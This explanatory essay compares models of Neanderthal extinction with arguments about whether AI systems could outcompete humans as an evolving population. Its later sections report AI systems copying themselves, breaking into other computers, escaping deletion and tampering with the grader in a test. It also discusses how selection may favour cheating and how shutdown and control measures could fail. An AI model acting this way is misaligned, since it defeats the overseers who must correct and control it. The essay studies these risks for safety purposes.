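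Low numbers can also reduce births directly, which ecologists call an Allee effect. In a sparse population, people have trouble finding partners, and there may be too few adults to hunt large animals together or help raise children. Vaesen and colleagues used this formula:

share of women giving birth each year = 0.33 × N / (N + A)

Here N is the population size, and A is the population size at which births fall to half their normal rate. In a very large population, a third of the women give birth each year, so a woman's births are about three years apart. If A is 301, the gap is about four years in a population of 1,000 and widens to about six years when 300 people are left. A population that started at 1,000 with this value of A died out in all ten runs.

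Vaesen and colleagues point out that birth intervals among recent hunter-gatherers range from 2.3 to 5.4 years, so an interval of four years is not unusual. But the groups with long intervals have survived, presumably because fewer of their children die. Nobody has measured A for Neanderthals or modern humans. For a population of 70,000 to die out in this way, births would have to fall by half when roughly 19,000 people were left. That is conceivable if those people lived in scattered groups that rarely met, but not if neighbouring groups were in regular contact.

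Benjamin Peter, a geneticist who studied the June 2026 genomes, told Day that the population in Belgium and France "does not seem to be dying out". Healthy genomes are weaker evidence against Allee effects and bad luck, which could wipe out a small population too quickly to leave a genetic trace.

Neanderthals had lived in small populations for several hundred thousand years, so low numbers alone do not explain why they vanished when they did. Vaesen and colleagues suggest that a small population can survive for a very long time before dying out by chance, and that modern humans may have sped up the Neanderthals' extinction by settling between their groups and isolating them from one another. The newcomers would not have needed to take any food. This would be a passive form of interference competition, because the newcomers would have blocked access to mates who were still there.

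### A small fall in births

In *Living on the edge* (2019), Degioanni, Bonenfant and colleagues looked for the smallest change in births that could have caused the Neanderthals' extinction. They started with 35,000 simulated females in three connected regions, chose birth and death rates that kept the population steady on average, and varied those rates at random from year to year. Then they lowered the birth rate of women aged 18 to 20, who made up about a tenth of the females.

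| Fall in births to women aged 18 to 20 | Runs in which the population fell below 5,000 | Average time to reach that point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | not reported |
| 2.7% | 53% | 11,200 years |
| About 5% | 75% | 7,100 years |
| 8% | 93% | 4,800 years |

As in Zubrow's model, small changes compound. If 0.4 percent fewer infants survive their first year, each generation is about 0.4 percent smaller than the one before. After 400 generations, or 10,000 years, only a fifth of the population is left. In the simulations, this drop in infant survival led to extinction in about 10,000 years.

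Extinction is easier in this model than it would be in reality. Birth and death rates do not improve as the population shrinks, although each survivor should then have more food. In the competition equations, that extra food lets a shrinking population recover unless a rival takes the food. Degioanni and colleagues also counted a population as extinct once it fell below 5,000, the lowest estimate of the total Neanderthal population. In the simulations by Vaesen and colleagues, populations of 5,000, and even much smaller ones, could last 10,000 years unless strong Allee effects reduced their births.

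Degioanni and colleagues suggest that hunger reduced fertility, and that either a worsening climate or competition with modern humans could have caused the hunger. They doubt that epidemics or war wiped out the Neanderthals, because a 10 percent fall in adult survival eliminated the simulated population much too fast. But a smaller rise in deaths from disease or violence would have eliminated the population as slowly as the fall in births did.

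### Absorption through interbreeding

None of these three models includes interbreeding. In *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, small parties of modern humans join Neanderthal communities again and again, and the two populations have children together. Let χ (chi) be the share of a community that consists of newcomers each time. After j rounds of immigration, the share of Neanderthal DNA that remains is:

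q = (1 − χ)ʲ

The share of people who have two modern human copies of a given gene is (1 − q)². For this share to reach 99 percent, q must fall to about 0.5 percent. The number of rounds needed is:

j = ln(0.005) / ln(1 − χ)

If newcomers make up 5 percent of the community each time, this takes about 103 rounds. The time then depends on how far apart the rounds are:

| Newcomers per round | Rounds needed | Years, with a round every 50 years | Years, with a round every 100 years | Years, with a round every 150 years |
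|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 527 | 26,300 | 52,700 | 79,000 |
| 2% | 262 | 13,100 | 26,200 | 39,300 |
| 5% | 103 | 5,200 | 10,300 | 15,500 |
| 8% | 64 | 3,200 | 6,400 | 9,500 |

Amadei, Lin and Fattorini conclude from their model that between 0.8 and 8 percent per round could have replaced almost all Neanderthal DNA in 10,000 to 30,000 years.

This model assumes some displacement as well as interbreeding, even though neither population is better at anything. Each community stays the same size, so for every newcomer who joins, a resident must leave, die or stop having children. If newcomers joined without taking anyone's place, the Neanderthal share of the DNA would still fall, but the number of copies of Neanderthal genes would not.

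Ancient DNA counts against this version of events. In the model, only about 7 percent of a community's DNA is still Neanderthal halfway through the process, so most late Neanderthals should have had mainly modern human ancestry. But the Vindija genome is only about 2.5 percent modern human, and no late Neanderthal sampled so far shows signs of recent interbreeding. Amadei, Lin and Fattorini acknowledge that the Vindija genome seems to conflict with their model, and suggest that Neanderthals who were still recognizable at that stage belonged to isolated communities that few newcomers had reached. Evidence reported in June 2026 makes that harder to believe, because it shows that the Belgian Neanderthals were not so isolated from other Neanderthals.

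Stringer's suggestion that Neanderthals joined modern human groups fits the DNA evidence better. Currie and Meneganzin (2022) consider this possibility in *Not by demography alone* but think it may describe what happened in particular places better than the whole extinction.

The 1 to 2 percent of Neanderthal DNA in most people outside Africa does not show how many Neanderthals joined modern human groups. If everyone had the same number of descendants, 5,000 Neanderthals in a mixed population of 250,000 would leave 2 percent, and so would 100 Neanderthals in a mixed population of 5,000. Modern humans might have absorbed the entire Neanderthal population in the first case, but only a few bands in the second.

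### What specialists believe

Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt (2021), in *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology*, asked specialists to rate from 0 to 6 how much various factors contributed to the Neanderthals' disappearance. They emailed 622 researchers who had recently published on Neanderthals and recruited others through Twitter. Of those who received the email, 29.2 percent responded. In total, 216 people rated at least one factor.

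| Factor | Average score |
|---|---|
| Population size | 4.44 |
| Climate | 3.20 |
| Social advantages of modern humans | 3.19 |
| Inbreeding | 3.12 |
| Chance variation in births, deaths and sex ratio | 3.03 |
| Epidemics | 2.76 |
| Allee effects | 2.74 |
| Economic advantages of modern humans | 2.63 |
| Technological advantages of modern humans | 2.60 |
| Cognitive advantages of modern humans | 2.19 |
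| Physical advantages of modern humans | 1.51 |

In Vaesen and colleagues' survey of specialists, ratings averaged 3.41 for demographic factors, 3.08 for environmental factors and 2.40 for competitive advantages. Greater intelligence, which most comparisons with AI take for granted, ranked second to last among the individual factors. Respondents agreed more about demography than about the other two groups of factors. The researchers concluded that specialists regard demography as the main cause. They found no meaningful link between respondents' answers and their social and political attitudes, although some archaeologists had suspected one.

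Demography has the highest average only because it includes population size. Currie and Meneganzin point out that without that item the average falls to 2.96, below the environmental score. They add that the item is ambiguous. Every extinction is a fall in population size to zero, so respondents could score it highly without having any view on what caused the fall. The list did not include absorption, and only two respondents added it. The answers date from 2020, and specialists who have seen the 2026 genomes might now give inbreeding a lower score.

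### Is demography a separate cause?

Currie and Meneganzin have a more basic objection to demographic explanations. Competition acts through births and deaths, so "they had too few children" and "their rivals took their food" can describe the same event. Currie and Meneganzin compare this with the Black Death, which spread fast partly because Europeans lived close together. They did so because they had built towns, so crowding and towns shouldn't be counted as independent causes.

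Currie and Meneganzin apply the same reasoning to each demographic model. In the migration model, modern humans keep arriving because Africa supports more bands, which is a fact about the environment. In the fertility model, something has to make women less fertile, and fertility is part of fitness. In the small-population model, something has to keep the population small. They suggest that repeated climate swings kept it small, or that the Neanderthals' way of life was good enough until competitors arrived.

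Small numbers do not doom a population either. Mountain gorillas have declined over the past 100,000 years and have very little genetic diversity, yet they have survived at low numbers for thousands of generations. The recent threat to them comes from people who poach them and move into their habitat. Neanderthals likewise survived at low numbers until modern humans arrived.

Kolodny and Feldman wrote that an explanation that assumes no advantage "should a priori be preferred" because it is simpler. Currie and Meneganzin reject this too, because an explanation that relied only on competition would be just as simple, and there is good reason to think that both climate and competition affected the Neanderthals. They accept one exception to their argument, a run of bad luck in births and deaths, which needs no cause in the environment or in competition.

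The objection counts against treating demography as an alternative to the other causes, but it doesn't support the idea that modern humans were more capable. A larger homeland gave modern humans more reinforcements, which would have helped them even if they hunted no better than the Neanderthals.

### Inflow against ability

A simple calculation shows how much better the residents would have to be to withstand a steady inflow. Suppose that newcomers from outside take over a share m of the territories in every generation, and that residents otherwise leave 1 + s times as many descendants as the newcomers already there. Leaving luck aside, when residents are rare their share changes in each generation by this factor:

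(1 + s)(1 − m)

The residents recover only if the factor is above 1, which for small values means s must be larger than m. Residents with a 1 percent advantage still disappear if newcomers take over 2 percent of the territories each generation. If the two populations are equally capable, any steady inflow is enough to replace the residents, as in the earlier example of territories refilled from outside Europe.

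This only holds if the newcomers take places that residents would otherwise have filled. If they add new places, for example by living on food the residents cannot use, the residents become a smaller share of the population but need not decline in number.

Absorption can produce the same decline in a resident population as competitive exclusion, in which the residents have too few surviving children. Residents who are being absorbed may have plenty of surviving children, but those children grow up as members of the other population. To tell the two processes apart, researchers would need to know what became of the children as well as how many residents remained.

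Exclusion and absorption also call for different protection. A separate niche protects a population from exclusion, but its members can still leave to join the other population. Isolation prevents this, but it is dangerous for a small population, whose members must then find all their partners and helpers among themselves.

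## Do AI systems compete with humans as a population?

The competition equations could clearly apply to Neanderthals and modern humans, because both were animals that ate, bred and died. They apply to AI only if AI systems form something like a population and that population depends on things that people also need.

### Do AI systems evolve?

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems meet the three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. AI systems vary, because developers adapt them to different uses. Later versions resemble earlier ones, because developers build on old code, data and designs. Some versions spread more than others, because people copy what sells. Hendrycks compares this to web browsers. Users left Internet Explorer for Chrome, and Microsoft eventually built its new browser on Chrome's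 underlying technology, so Chrome's features spread even though browsers do not reproduce.

Hendrycks relies on the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is the trait, w is the number of copies a variant leaves in the next generation, and a bar marks an average. The first term measures selection and is positive if variants with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term is the average change in the trait between a variant and its successors.

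Suppose two chatbots are equally common. One agrees with users' false statements 10 percent of the time, and the other 20 percent. Users prefer the more flattering one, so 1.5 copies of it are made for every copy of the other. Selection then raises the average rate of agreement from 15 to 16 percent. If the developers also retrain both chatbots to agree 3 percentage points less often, the average falls to 13 percent, even though selection still favours flattery.

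Much of the dispute over Hendrycks's argument is in effect about that second term. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but consider these a bare minimum. In a typical case of Darwinian evolution, offspring inherit from one or two parents, with small blind changes. AI developers, by contrast, borrow ideas from competitors, sometimes start again from a new design, and have some idea of what each change will do. Hendrycks expects selection to favour "selfish" systems, which spread at the expense of others, with or without intent. Boudry and Friederich reply that designers who make most of the changes can also make the systems obedient.

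The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey is stricter still. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), he describes today's language models as a case of "persistence without descent". The models accumulate changes as companies retrain and update them, but they have no offspring of their own, so Rainey does not count this as Darwinian evolution. Other biologists would, and *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that selection can change a population whose members never reproduce. The disagreement is partly about what "evolution" should cover.

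Competitive exclusion does not require evolution. The depositors in Hardin's savings bank never evolve, yet one ends up with everything because that depositor's money grows faster. AI could likewise crowd people out if companies kept installing more copies of one unchanging model. Evolution still matters because it could produce systems that keep spreading after people want them to stop.

### Who controls the copying?

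Whether AI systems could compete with humans as a population depends on how systems are selected for copying. *Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment. An early example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a program in which pieces of code copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved in it without anyone designing them.

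Müller and colleagues think AI research is moving towards the ecosystem end. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which takes a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a new version of it, and tests the result. Boudry objects in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people chose the two sets of programming problems used as tests, so people are still the breeders.

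Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or broke into other computers and installed copies there. They accept that this ability did not evolve, but argue that it makes uncontrolled evolution possible.

An AI system's ability to copy itself does not guarantee that its population will grow. Escaped copies need computers to run on, and defenders will try to find and delete them. A small population grows only if each copy makes, on average, more than one further copy before defenders delete it. If each makes 1.2, ten copies become about 60 after ten rounds of copying and deletion, but if each makes 0.8, only about one is left. Experiments on self-copying do not measure this number, because it also depends on how fast defenders work.

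Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators check five things:

- whether a system can create new instances by itself
- whether its memory, tools or code carry over to later versions
- whether it can alter them
- whether anything selects among the results
- whether it can reach outside resources, such as cloud computers

Some commercial agents already have lasting memory and access to the web. But companies still decide how much computing power each model gets, so the AI systems that use most of the electricity are in a breeder scenario.

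### What the two would compete for

According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's press release for the April paper, people and AI share resources, so an efficient self-copying system will sooner or later divert some that people need to survive. This follows only for resources that people and AI both use and that are in short supply.

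**Electricity** comes from the same grid for both. A kilowatt-hour that a data centre uses raises a household's bill about as much as one that a neighbour uses. Per unit of electricity, the competition coefficient is therefore about 1, the same as between two households. But people can build more power stations. Suppose a data centre's demand pushes up the price until suppliers produce s extra units and other users give up d units. The share that the data centre takes from other users is then:

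d / (s + d)

In a made-up example, other users might give up 80 of every 100 units of electricity that a new data centre uses in its first year, before anyone can build a power station. Five years later, with new stations running, they might give up only 5. Competition for anything that people can produce more of is strongest while demand grows faster than supply.

**Land** is different because its total area is fixed. *The Limits to AIs*, an essay that the chemist Ugo Bardi wrote with the AI system Claude, treats land as the main resource over which AI and humans would compete. Bardi expects AI to run on solar power, which needs sunlit ground, as farming does, and warns that people could be "paneled out".

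For now there is plenty of land for solar panels. Bardi estimates that the best sites on Earth receive an average of about 200 watts of sunlight per square metre. If panels turn a fifth of this into electricity, a data centre that draws one gigawatt needs 25 square kilometres of them. One percent of the Sahara would supply about 3,600 gigawatts, roughly the world's present electricity output. But if demand kept doubling, the area needed would grow from 1 percent of the Sahara to all of it in fewer than seven doublings.

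**Materials** such as copper and silicon go into both computers and household goods. Mining can expand, and recyclers can recover metal from old machines, so the competition is partial. Bardi expects it to become severe in the long run, because people have already dug up the richest deposits and AI would take much of what remains.

Capital that pays for a data centre cannot also pay for a block of flats. But AI systems do not own this capital. Investors move it and collect the profits, so people who wanted the flats and own no shares in the data centre lose out.

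AI systems and humans overlap most directly in **paid work**, because an employer who gives a task to AI does not also pay a person to do it. Hendrycks counts this as "selfish" behaviour on the AI's part, even though the AI has no such intention. Tilman's R* rule offers an analogy, with the price of a task in place of the level of food. Suppose a translator needs to earn 20 dollars per document to make a living, while running an AI system costs 2 dollars per document. Once competition among AI providers pushes the price below 20 dollars, nobody can live on translating. But unlike the algae in Tilman's theory, which cannot change their diet, a translator can look for other work, and the total amount of work is not fixed.

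Attention is limited to 24 hours per person per day. An hour spent talking to a chatbot might otherwise have gone to a friend, though it might also have gone to television. But attention comes only from people, so AI products that depend on it would decline if the human population did, which makes them more like parasites than competitors in this respect.

AI systems therefore overlap with humans most in their use of work and capital, which give people income and influence, and least in their use of food and farmland. If competition with AI harms people, most of them should notice a loss of income or influence long before they run short of food.

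Under Chesson's rule, a small niche overlap with AI protects people only if AI's fitness advantage is not too large. Hendrycks expects AI to become vastly fitter than humans in every respect. But people's fitness and AI's can't be measured on a common scale, so nobody can work out how small the overlap would have to be.

### Which terms carry over?

Some of the other terms in the competition equations are easier to apply to AI.

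| Term | Nearest equivalent for AI | Can anyone measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Population size | Computing power in use | Yes, approximately. The number of copies means little, because an operator can start or stop thousands in minutes |
| Maximum growth rate | How fast computing power grows when money and electricity are plentiful | Yes, but it depends on how fast people build |
| Carrying capacity | The computing power that available electricity, chips and spending can support | Only for a given moment, because people keep expanding all three |
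| Competition coefficient | How much AI's use of a resource reduces what people get | For single resources such as electricity, but not for human survival as a whole |
| Growth rate when rare | Whether a few remaining copies would multiply again | In principle for escaped copies. For commercial AI, it depends on whether people want more |

The equations also fit humans poorly. In them, a population grows when it has more resources, but people in rich countries tend to have fewer children than people in poor ones. In many rich countries, food is plentiful but births are too low to replace the population. Losing a job to an AI system might or might not lead someone to have fewer children. Without knowing which, nobody can turn lost wages into a competition coefficient for the human population, so for humanity as a whole the coefficient is only a metaphor.

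### Would AI leave the Earth to people?

Bardi doubts that competition over land would end in human extinction, and expects a boundary between people and AI like the treeline on a mountain. Trees shade out grass below the treeline, but above it, where it is too cold for trees, grass grows without competition from them. Solar panels work best in deserts, where few people live, and worst in forests, monsoon valleys and the far north. Bardi estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the world's ice-free land is bad for solar power but decent for people.

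Bardi then expects AI to move most of its computing into space. A panel in orbit receives 1,360 watts per square metre day and night, about seven times as much as a panel at the best sites on the ground. Bardi puts the practical advantage at ten to fifteen times. AI would still need minerals, but it could get many of them from the Moon, Mars and asteroids.

The comparison with a treeline is imperfect because solar panels still work under cloudy skies, though less well, as Bardi concedes. Trees cannot grow above the treeline at all, however crowded the forest below becomes. A growing population usually fills the best places first, then spreads into poorer ones. People would keep the cloudy regions only as long as each new panel earned more elsewhere, and a panel in orbit would have to earn enough to cover the cost of launching, cooling and shielding the computers.

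Even if Bardi is right, people would still be displaced. Bardi expects humans in that future to be fewer, short of minerals and probably less technologically advanced than people today. They would keep a niche, but it would be narrower.

### The off switch

The most obvious difference between AI and a rival species is that people build AI, pay for its electricity and can switch it off.

Hendrycks replies that switching AI off can become too costly, even when it remains possible. A company is more likely to keep a system that is part of everything it does than one that is easy to remove, whether or not anyone planned it that way. A company that removes its AI may also lose customers to competitors that keep theirs.

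Müller and colleagues compare attempts to control escaped AI to treating bacteria with antibiotics. If a drug kills 99 percent of bacteria and the rest survive because of an inherited trait, the next generation will all be resistant. Any imperfect method of deleting AI systems would likewise favour those best at avoiding it.

Boudry agrees that escaped AI would be hard to eliminate, but expects an arms race with no final winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. He also points out that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. This is less reassuring if AI is a competitor, because a parasite needs its host but a competitor does better without its rival. Boudry himself mentions the exception that humans helped wipe out several large animals at the end of the Ice Age. He thinks escaped AI would do less damage because it would have to compete with obedient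 AI working for people.

AI also needs human industry. People make its chips and run its power lines and mines, so if AI displaced them today, it would soon stop working. This dependence protects people strongly for now, but the protection weakens as machines take over the work, a possibility that Lo and Zhao include in their model. It also covers only as many people as the industry needs, which could be a small part of humanity.

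### Customers as breeders

Boudry and Friederich compare AI to domesticated animals. In *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, an article for Human Progress, Boudry defines domestication as control over reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most roam freely and choose their own mates.

Darwin noted that people can unintentionally transform a breed by keeping the animals they prize most, as *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution* recounts. Most AI customers do something similar when they pay for the model they find most useful.

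Müller and colleagues object that AI has too many breeders. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and some people will select for addictiveness or skill at hacking. Boudry answers that dogs and medieval crops had thousands of breeders too. He thinks breeders' differing tastes make it less likely that all AI will evolve towards one selfish type.

A stronger objection is that AI developers select for intelligence, which might make systems harder to control, whereas farmers bred animals for milk or fur, which did not. Boudry points out that chess programs now far outplay every human and are no harder to control than before. But a chess program can only choose chess moves, while today's agents can operate computers. According to Lo and Zhao, much of the agents' activity in the OpenAI test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face went into understanding, fooling or tampering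 with the system that graded them. A developer who relies on such grades may select systems that are good at cheating.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that breeders have always judged animals by outward traits without understanding what produced them. He also argues that a language model in use gains nothing by deceiving people, because deception does not affect its future copies. That is less true during development, when companies use test results to help decide which version to release.

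Domestication also does little to protect people who are not the customers. Boudry and Friederich note that humans and their livestock now make up more than 96 percent of the mass of all mammals. Cattle spread while under human control, because people wanted more of them and turned wild animals' habitat into pasture. Perfectly obedient AI could similarly displace people who do not own any, because its owners chose it to serve their own interests.

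### Merging with AI

People and AI might also combine, in which case it would make little sense to treat them as two competing populations. Bownds (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, quotes the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg, who argue that humans and AI could become so dependent on each other that selection acts on them as a unit. Their model is the complex cell, which began when one microbe came to live inside another. According to heise online's *Research*, Rainey and Hochberg see early signs of this dependence in AI's influence on people's careers and choice of partners.

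A merger would protect people best if humans and AI could reproduce only together. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, imagines parents' AI devices passing their algorithms to their children's devices. An AI lineage that spread only this way would die out if its human family did, so it would do better when the family thrived. But today's models spread from companies to millions of unrelated users at once, and a model can gain users while any one family dies out.

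Hybrid companies, with human owners and machine-run operations, are closer to what exists now. They would compete with one another and with people who have no AI. The *Scientific American* essay predicts that they will cause extreme inequality, as owners profit and other people lose their jobs. Partners that merge can also lose their independence. In the press release on idw, a German science news service, one of the researchers says that many of life's great transitions "involved a loss of autonomy".

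### Foresight and law

Unlike Neanderthals, people can see displacement coming and pass laws against it. Hendrycks accepts that worldwide coordination could stop the competition that drives selection. But a company or country that holds back alone may fall behind those that do not. Boudry warns against banning a technology merely because someone can imagine a catastrophe, since a ban also takes away the technology's benefits, and gives the opposition to nuclear power as an example.

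Even so, both sides want to restrict how AI systems reproduce. Müller and colleagues want people to keep complete, central control over the reproduction of AI systems, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Rana and Singh add that developers should keep records of each system's ancestry and run shutdown tests. Such rules could prevent an AI population from growing outside human control, but they would not limit companies' purchases of AI to do work that people now do.

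## Under what conditions would humans and AI coexist?

Lo and Zhao test Butler's idea that machines will treat people kindly because they need people. In their model, the growth of each population depends on how the other behaves. Coexistence depends on how much of AI's activity helps people and on whether the AI systems that help can outgrow those that don't, whereas in the competition equations it depends on how much the two populations overlap.

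### Helping people as insurance

The model's unit of AI is the copy, a fixed amount of computing power. One generation of an AI lineage is a cycle of training and use lasting three months to a year. In each cycle, a copy either puts everything it earns into making more copies or gives up part of its earnings to provide people with a service, such as public health work. Lineages differ in how often their copies help, and they pass this tendency on.

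AI lineages that help people might survive competition from lineages that never help, even though helping slows their growth. All the copies in a lineage can fail at once, for example through a flaw in their shared weights or a power cut. People then repair some of the copies, favouring those that helped them. A lineage that never helps grows fastest in normal times but may lose almost everything in such a failure.

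The underlying idea comes from *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (Brennan and Lo, 2012), which describes animals that nest either in a valley or on a plateau. In three generations out of four, on average, the weather is sunny and only valley nests succeed. In the rest, it rains, the valley floods and only plateau nests succeed. Any single animal does best by choosing the valley. In a simulation, a group that always chose the valley grew from 10 animals to about 16 million in 13 generations, and then the first rain wiped it out. A group whose members chose the valley three times out of four numbered 174 million by generation 25. Mixing is better for the group because every nest has the same weather. If each nest had its own weather, always choosing the valley would be best.

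### How much helping does selection favour?

Suppose that people repair every helpful copy and no others, and that AI cannot repair itself. Let p be the probability of a shared failure in any cycle, c the fraction of its earnings that a copy gives up by helping, and f the share of copies that help. The lineage's growth is proportional to 1 − cf in a normal cycle and to f in a failure. Apart from a constant, its long-run growth rate is therefore:

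p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − cf)

A lineage's long-run growth rate is highest when its helpful share, f, equals p/c. Selection favours this share because the lineage with the highest long-run growth rate eventually outnumbers the others.

In the more general case, people make mistakes and AI can do some of its own repairs. If people do nothing for AI except repair it, the share that selection favours is:

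f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)h/(2s − 1)

Here s measures how accurately people target their repairs. They repair a helpful copy with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so an s of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The symbol h is AI's capacity to repair itself, as a fraction of people's capacity to repair it. The share is 0 if the result is negative and 1 if the result is above 1.

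The term p/c is the value of helping as insurance. It is larger when failures are common and helping takes little from the helper. The term containing 1 − s is leakage, the repairs that go to copies that did not help. The term containing h is substitution, because a lineage that can repair itself has less need to earn repairs from people. Leakage and substitution are both divided by 2s − 1, which shrinks as targeting becomes less accurate, so both grow.

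Suppose that a lineage fails in 2 percent of cycles and that helping costs 10 percent of a copy's earnings. The insurance term is then 0.20, and the helpful share depends on targeting and self-repair:

| Targeting accuracy | Self-repair, relative to human repair | Leakage | Substitution | Helpful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 0 | 0.010 | 0.19 |
| 95% | 1% | 0.054 | 0.011 | 0.13 |
| 86% | 1% | 0.191 | 0.014 | 0 |
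| 100% | 10% | 0 | 0.098 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 21% | 0 | 0.206 | 0 |

Even under the best conditions, only about a fifth of the copies help. None help once AI can repair itself even about a fifth as well as people can repair it, however accurately people target their repairs.

People can get much more help by also rewarding helpful copies in normal times, for instance with extra computing power. In the case with 95 percent accuracy, a reward worth 5 percent of a copy's normal earnings raises the helpful share from 0.13 to 0.30. A reward of about 11 percent fully offsets what a copy loses by helping, and selection then favours lineages in which every copy helps. Companies already do something similar when they give more computing power to the models that customers like. But customers pay for what helps them, which may not help people in general.

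### How much helping do people need?

Selection can favour some helping without favouring enough of it for people to survive. In the model, the human population grows at this rate in each human generation:

g + E × (fb − (1 − f)d)

Here g is the growth rate without AI, b is the benefit from helpful activity and d is the harm from self-directed activity. E is people's exposure to AI, which rises with the number of AI copies per person. If exposure can rise no higher than Eₘₐₓ, the helpful share that people need is:

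(d − g/Eₘₐₓ)/(b + d)

If selection favours a larger share than this, both populations keep growing. If it favours a smaller share, the number of AIs keeps growing relative to the number of people, and the human population eventually shrinks towards zero.

This result requires that AI can outgrow people without their help, even after allowing for failures:

M × ((1 − p) ln m + p ln a) > g

Lo and Zhao put M, the number of AI generations in a human generation, at 25 to 120. In a normal cycle each self-directed copy leaves m copies, and if a failure occurs and humans don't help, it leaves a. Suppose a failure happens once in 50 cycles and AI can restore only one copy in a hundred by itself (a = 0.01). AI then has to grow by about 10 percent in every normal cycle to make up for its losses, and slightly more to outgrow people.

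Suppose people need a helpful share of at least 0.15. In the table, only the case with perfect targeting and 1 percent self-repair meets this requirement. With self-repair at 1 percent, people would need to target their repairs with at least 96 percent accuracy. With perfect targeting, self-repair could be no higher than about 5 percent.

A requirement of 0.15 is also fairly low. If exposure has no upper limit, this requirement implies that a helpful copy does almost six times as much good as a self-directed copy does harm. If the good and harm were equal, people would need half of all copies to help. Repairs alone could not achieve that in this example, because the insurance term limits the share of helpful copies to 0.20.

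### When there are too many copies to repair

AI can outgrow people's capacity to repair it. If that capacity is fixed, a larger AI population means less human repair for each copy, so self-repair matters relatively more even if AI gets no better at it. With perfect targeting and self-repair that starts at 1 percent of human repair, self-repair amounts to 5 percent once the AI population is about five times as large, and the helpful share falls below 0.15. Once the population is about 20 times as large, selection favours no helping at all. If the population grows by 10 percent per cycle with no failures, the fivefold increase takes about 17 cycles, or 4 to 17 years.

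This loss is permanent if AI can grow without people, because its numbers then keep rising. If it can't, failures eventually reduce its numbers, each copy gets more human repair, and helping becomes worthwhile again.

How far dilution applies depends on the type of repair. A technician can replace burnt-out chips in only one data centre at a time, but a software patch can fix a million copies as easily as one. In another part of their paper, Lo and Zhao assume that human repair works like the patch and does not become scarcer as AI multiplies.

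A lineage might also spend resources on getting better at repairing itself. In the model, selection favours either helping people or investing in self-repair, whichever gives more protection for the same resources. If self-repair gives even slightly more, the helpful share that selection favours drops straight to zero.

### When people leave the checking to others

Accurate targeting takes work, because someone has to find out which systems really helped. If everyone benefits from helpful AI, people who do no checking get the same benefit without the effort. Lo and Zhao model careful and careless people as two inherited types. When the benefits are shared equally, the effort of checking leaves careful people with slightly fewer children, and their type dies out. Targeting then becomes random and AI stops helping. If AI can outgrow people unaided, the human population also declines.

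Careful people can survive if they keep some of the benefit for themselves and there are enough of them to begin with. Suppose careful people never make mistakes and careless people choose at random. With the same failure rate and cost as before, and self-repair at 1 percent, AI does not help at all unless more than 72 percent of people are careful. To reach a helpful share of 0.15, about 93 percent must be careful. Below the critical number, being careful brings too little benefit to be worthwhile, so more people stop being careful.

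The least realistic part of this argument is the assumption that people inherit how carefully they check. People can change this within a year, and they can pay a regulator through taxes to check for everyone, as they do with food safety. But free-riding can happen without inheritance. For example, a company that uses AI may skip an expensive audit because it expects other companies to find any problems.

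A field experiment with clover shows how a helpful partnership can decay. Clover feeds bacteria in its roots, and in return they turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use. For *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown* (2026), Bedwell, Lakis and colleagues took soil from plots in Michigan that had received nitrogen fertilizer for 33 years and from neighbouring plots that had not. They added microbes from each soil to unfertilized clover seedlings in a greenhouse. Plants that got microbes from the fertilized plots grew 55 percent less than the others. The clover's main bacterial partner had become rarer in those plots, and a gene type associated with poor partners was more than 28 times as common in the plants' root nodules.

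Fertilized clover needs its bacteria less, so it may have stopped withholding food from the unhelpful ones. That would resemble people who stop checking which AI systems help them. But Bedwell and colleagues did not test this explanation and also suggest others, such as competition from other soil bacteria.

### If AI cannot repair itself

In this model, AI that cannot repair itself cannot eliminate people, even if it helps them too little. As the human population shrinks, so does its capacity to repair AI. Each failure then destroys more of the AI population, so AI does less harm to people and the human population recovers. In one simulation, people needed a helpful share of 0.32, but selection favoured only 0.20. The human population declined and the AI population collapsed. People then recovered, and AI began to grow again.

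If people completely lost the ability to repair AI, the next failure would end it. With a 2 percent chance of failure per cycle and 50 cycles in a human generation, there would be a 64 percent chance of this happening within one generation.

This partly supports Butler, but it is a weak guarantee. The human population could become very small before it recovered, and the model leaves out the bad luck that can wipe out a small group. The protection also works only through failures, because between them AI in the model multiplies without human help. Real AI today needs people all the time, so it depends on them more than AI in the model does.

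When AI can do some of its own repairs, the outcome can depend on luck. Lo and Zhao simulated 1,000 histories from the same starting point, assuming that a larger human population can do more repairs. At first AI helped too little, but it was scarce enough that the human population could still grow. In 52 percent of the histories, people became numerous enough within ten human generations to raise the helpful share above the level they needed. In one of these, AI failed five times in the first human generation, compared with only once in a history where people died out. Early failures protected people by holding AI back while the human population grew.

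### Where does the harm come from?

Lo and Zhao assume that AI that only copies itself harms people, and that the harm grows with AI's numbers. Their model does not explain why. If the harm at the highest exposure is smaller than people's natural growth, the required helpful share is zero or less, and people survive even if AI never helps them. Whether people can go extinct in the model therefore depends on how large the harm is assumed to be.

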